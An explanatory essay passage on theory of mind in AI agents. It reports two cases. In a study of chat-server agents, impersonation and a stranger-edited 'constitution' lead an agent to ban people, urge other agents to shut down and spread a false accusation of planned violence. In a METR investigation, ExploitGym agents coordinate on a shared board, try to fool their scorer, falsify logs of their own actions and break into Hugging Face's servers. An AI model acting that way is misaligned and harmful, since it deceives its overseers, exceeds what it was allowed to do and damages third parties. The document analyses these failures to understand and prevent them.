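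Two other agents, Doug and Mira, did better when a researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that someone had stolen his Discord account. Both recognised this as a probable trick. But they confirmed it by asking the Discord account, and its owner replied that he was still himself. A thief would have said the same, so the reply did not show who controlled the account. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account. An agent that considered what a thief would say would have noticed the problem, but it would still have needed an independent way to reach the owner to solve it.

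### Agents that set each other off

Some of the failures spread from one agent to others. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. They did this for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. The waste was small and each reply was reasonable in itself, but nothing in the instructions would ever have ended the conversation. A limit on the number of messages would have stopped it without either agent having to understand the other.

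People misread such exchanges too. The idea for the experiment came from an earlier conversation between agents that seemed to have got out of control. Their owner panicked and shut down Flux, and only later discovered that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

A more harmful case began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. He added holidays on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways, and on one of them Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence Jarvis too.

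Theory of mind could have made this worse or better, depending on whose mind Ash was considering. Ash might have written a more persuasive message if it had understood Flux better, but it might also have stopped following a stranger's rules if it had asked why the stranger kept adding them. These are inferences, since Shapira and colleagues did not vary the agents' ability to model others. A constitution that only the owner could edit would have been a simpler protection.

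After the two weeks, one researcher used the impersonation trick to tell Ash that a fictional person was planning violence, and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed everyone in its address book and others. It tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients of the email were asking the researcher about it. Asking about the message was a better response than forwarding it, and an agent that received such a message could do the same.

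Contact between agents also prevented harm. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. The two agents later posted summaries of their work, and Doug noticed that the researcher had made the same requests to both. He warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests. Doug's inference about the researcher's intentions was a useful application of theory of mind, and it depended on information that neither agent had alone. However, Mira might have accepted a false warning just as readily.

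### Knowing whom to serve

Shapira and colleagues write that several of these failures could be interpreted as deficits in theory of mind, such as losing track of what others know or misjudging who has authority. They connect these failures to the gap between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer found in games and SimpleToM found in stories. They also cite work showing that agents given vague instructions rarely ask for clarification and instead act on a confident guess. They note that people also often fail to use what they know about others.

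Their own, broader diagnosis is that the agents lacked what they call a stakeholder model, meaning a representation of whom they serve, who else their actions might affect and what they owe to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. Such a model is partly theory of mind, because an agent has to estimate what its owner would want. The rest is closer to a list of people and permissions, which a program outside the language model could enforce.

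Enforcement matters because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form, as tokens. Shapira and colleagues conclude that no such model can reliably tell genuine instructions from planted ones. They also say the agents failed to recognise when a task was beyond them and lost track of which channels were public. Understanding other people better would help an agent keep track of public channels only if it also knew who could see its messages.

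### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested language-model agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software by exploiting a particular flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened next in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

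OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of others doing the same. About 1,200 ended up sharing an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers.

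Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the passing answer to any of their tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, puts the time at four hours in a summary with the same title (2026). But the agents thought that using this answer would get them disqualified. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of their work to check how they got it. Their instructions also said they would fail if they used any other approach.

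As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answer would have passed. The agents spent days trying to fool a check that wasn't running, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Some also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found evidence of this in about 7% of the records it examined, all in small tests. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents always meant to deceive the automated scorer, never a person.

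If the agents had modeled the scorer more accurately, they would probably have spared Hugging Face, because they would have had no reason to look for clues about the scorer. This is an inference. They would also have cheated on their test successfully, and OpenAI might not have noticed. Because the scorer was a program, they needed an accurate response model of it, not a theory of its mind. They had good grounds for their false belief, and reasoning harder about the instructions and the paper would not have corrected it.

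### How the agents enlisted one another

The agents understood one another much better than they understood the scorer. They warned newcomers not to look at the passing answer, because they thought seeing it would count against them. To do this, they had to recognise that a newcomer didn't know the danger and might look, a step that many models in SimpleToM got wrong. One agent became the main coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

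Some agents recruited others for experiments that could ruin a participant's own task. They approached agents with little budget left, and told one that it had nothing to lose because it had already seen the forbidden answer. It is unclear whether this required theory of mind, since agents could announce their situation on the board. But the recruiters tailored their appeals to what recipients stood to lose, and understanding this better would presumably have made recruitment more effective and the attack larger.

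METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were active during it. Over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. The psychopathy studies found a similar gap in people between understanding others and holding back from harming them. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious.

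On a shared board that every agent reads, one refusal does little because the others can carry on. If each of 533 agents joins an attack with probability 0.9, about 480 will attack. In a line of agents where each reacts only to the one before, a single refusal ends the chain, so the same probability produces only nine reactions on average, even if the line is endless. To protect Hugging Face, an agent with doubts would have had to persuade the others or alert someone outside the group.

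The agents were also very similar. METR estimates that about 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Copies of one model are likely to find the same arguments convincing, just as Waymo's cars were likely to be uncertain at the same dark junctions. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

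OpenAI set the period that METR's investigators could cover, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The seven questions they agreed on with the company did not include whether the agents' behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. METR found that this model often made mistakes and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The number of participants is therefore more certain than the explanation of why they took part, which rests on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

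Most of the agents lacked restraint, and more theory of mind would not have given it to them. OpenAI could have reduced the harm more directly by removing the impossible tasks, which gave many agents their reason to cheat. Stricter isolation would have prevented the joint attack regardless of what the agents believed about the scorer or one another, but a single agent with an impossible task might still have tried to cheat.
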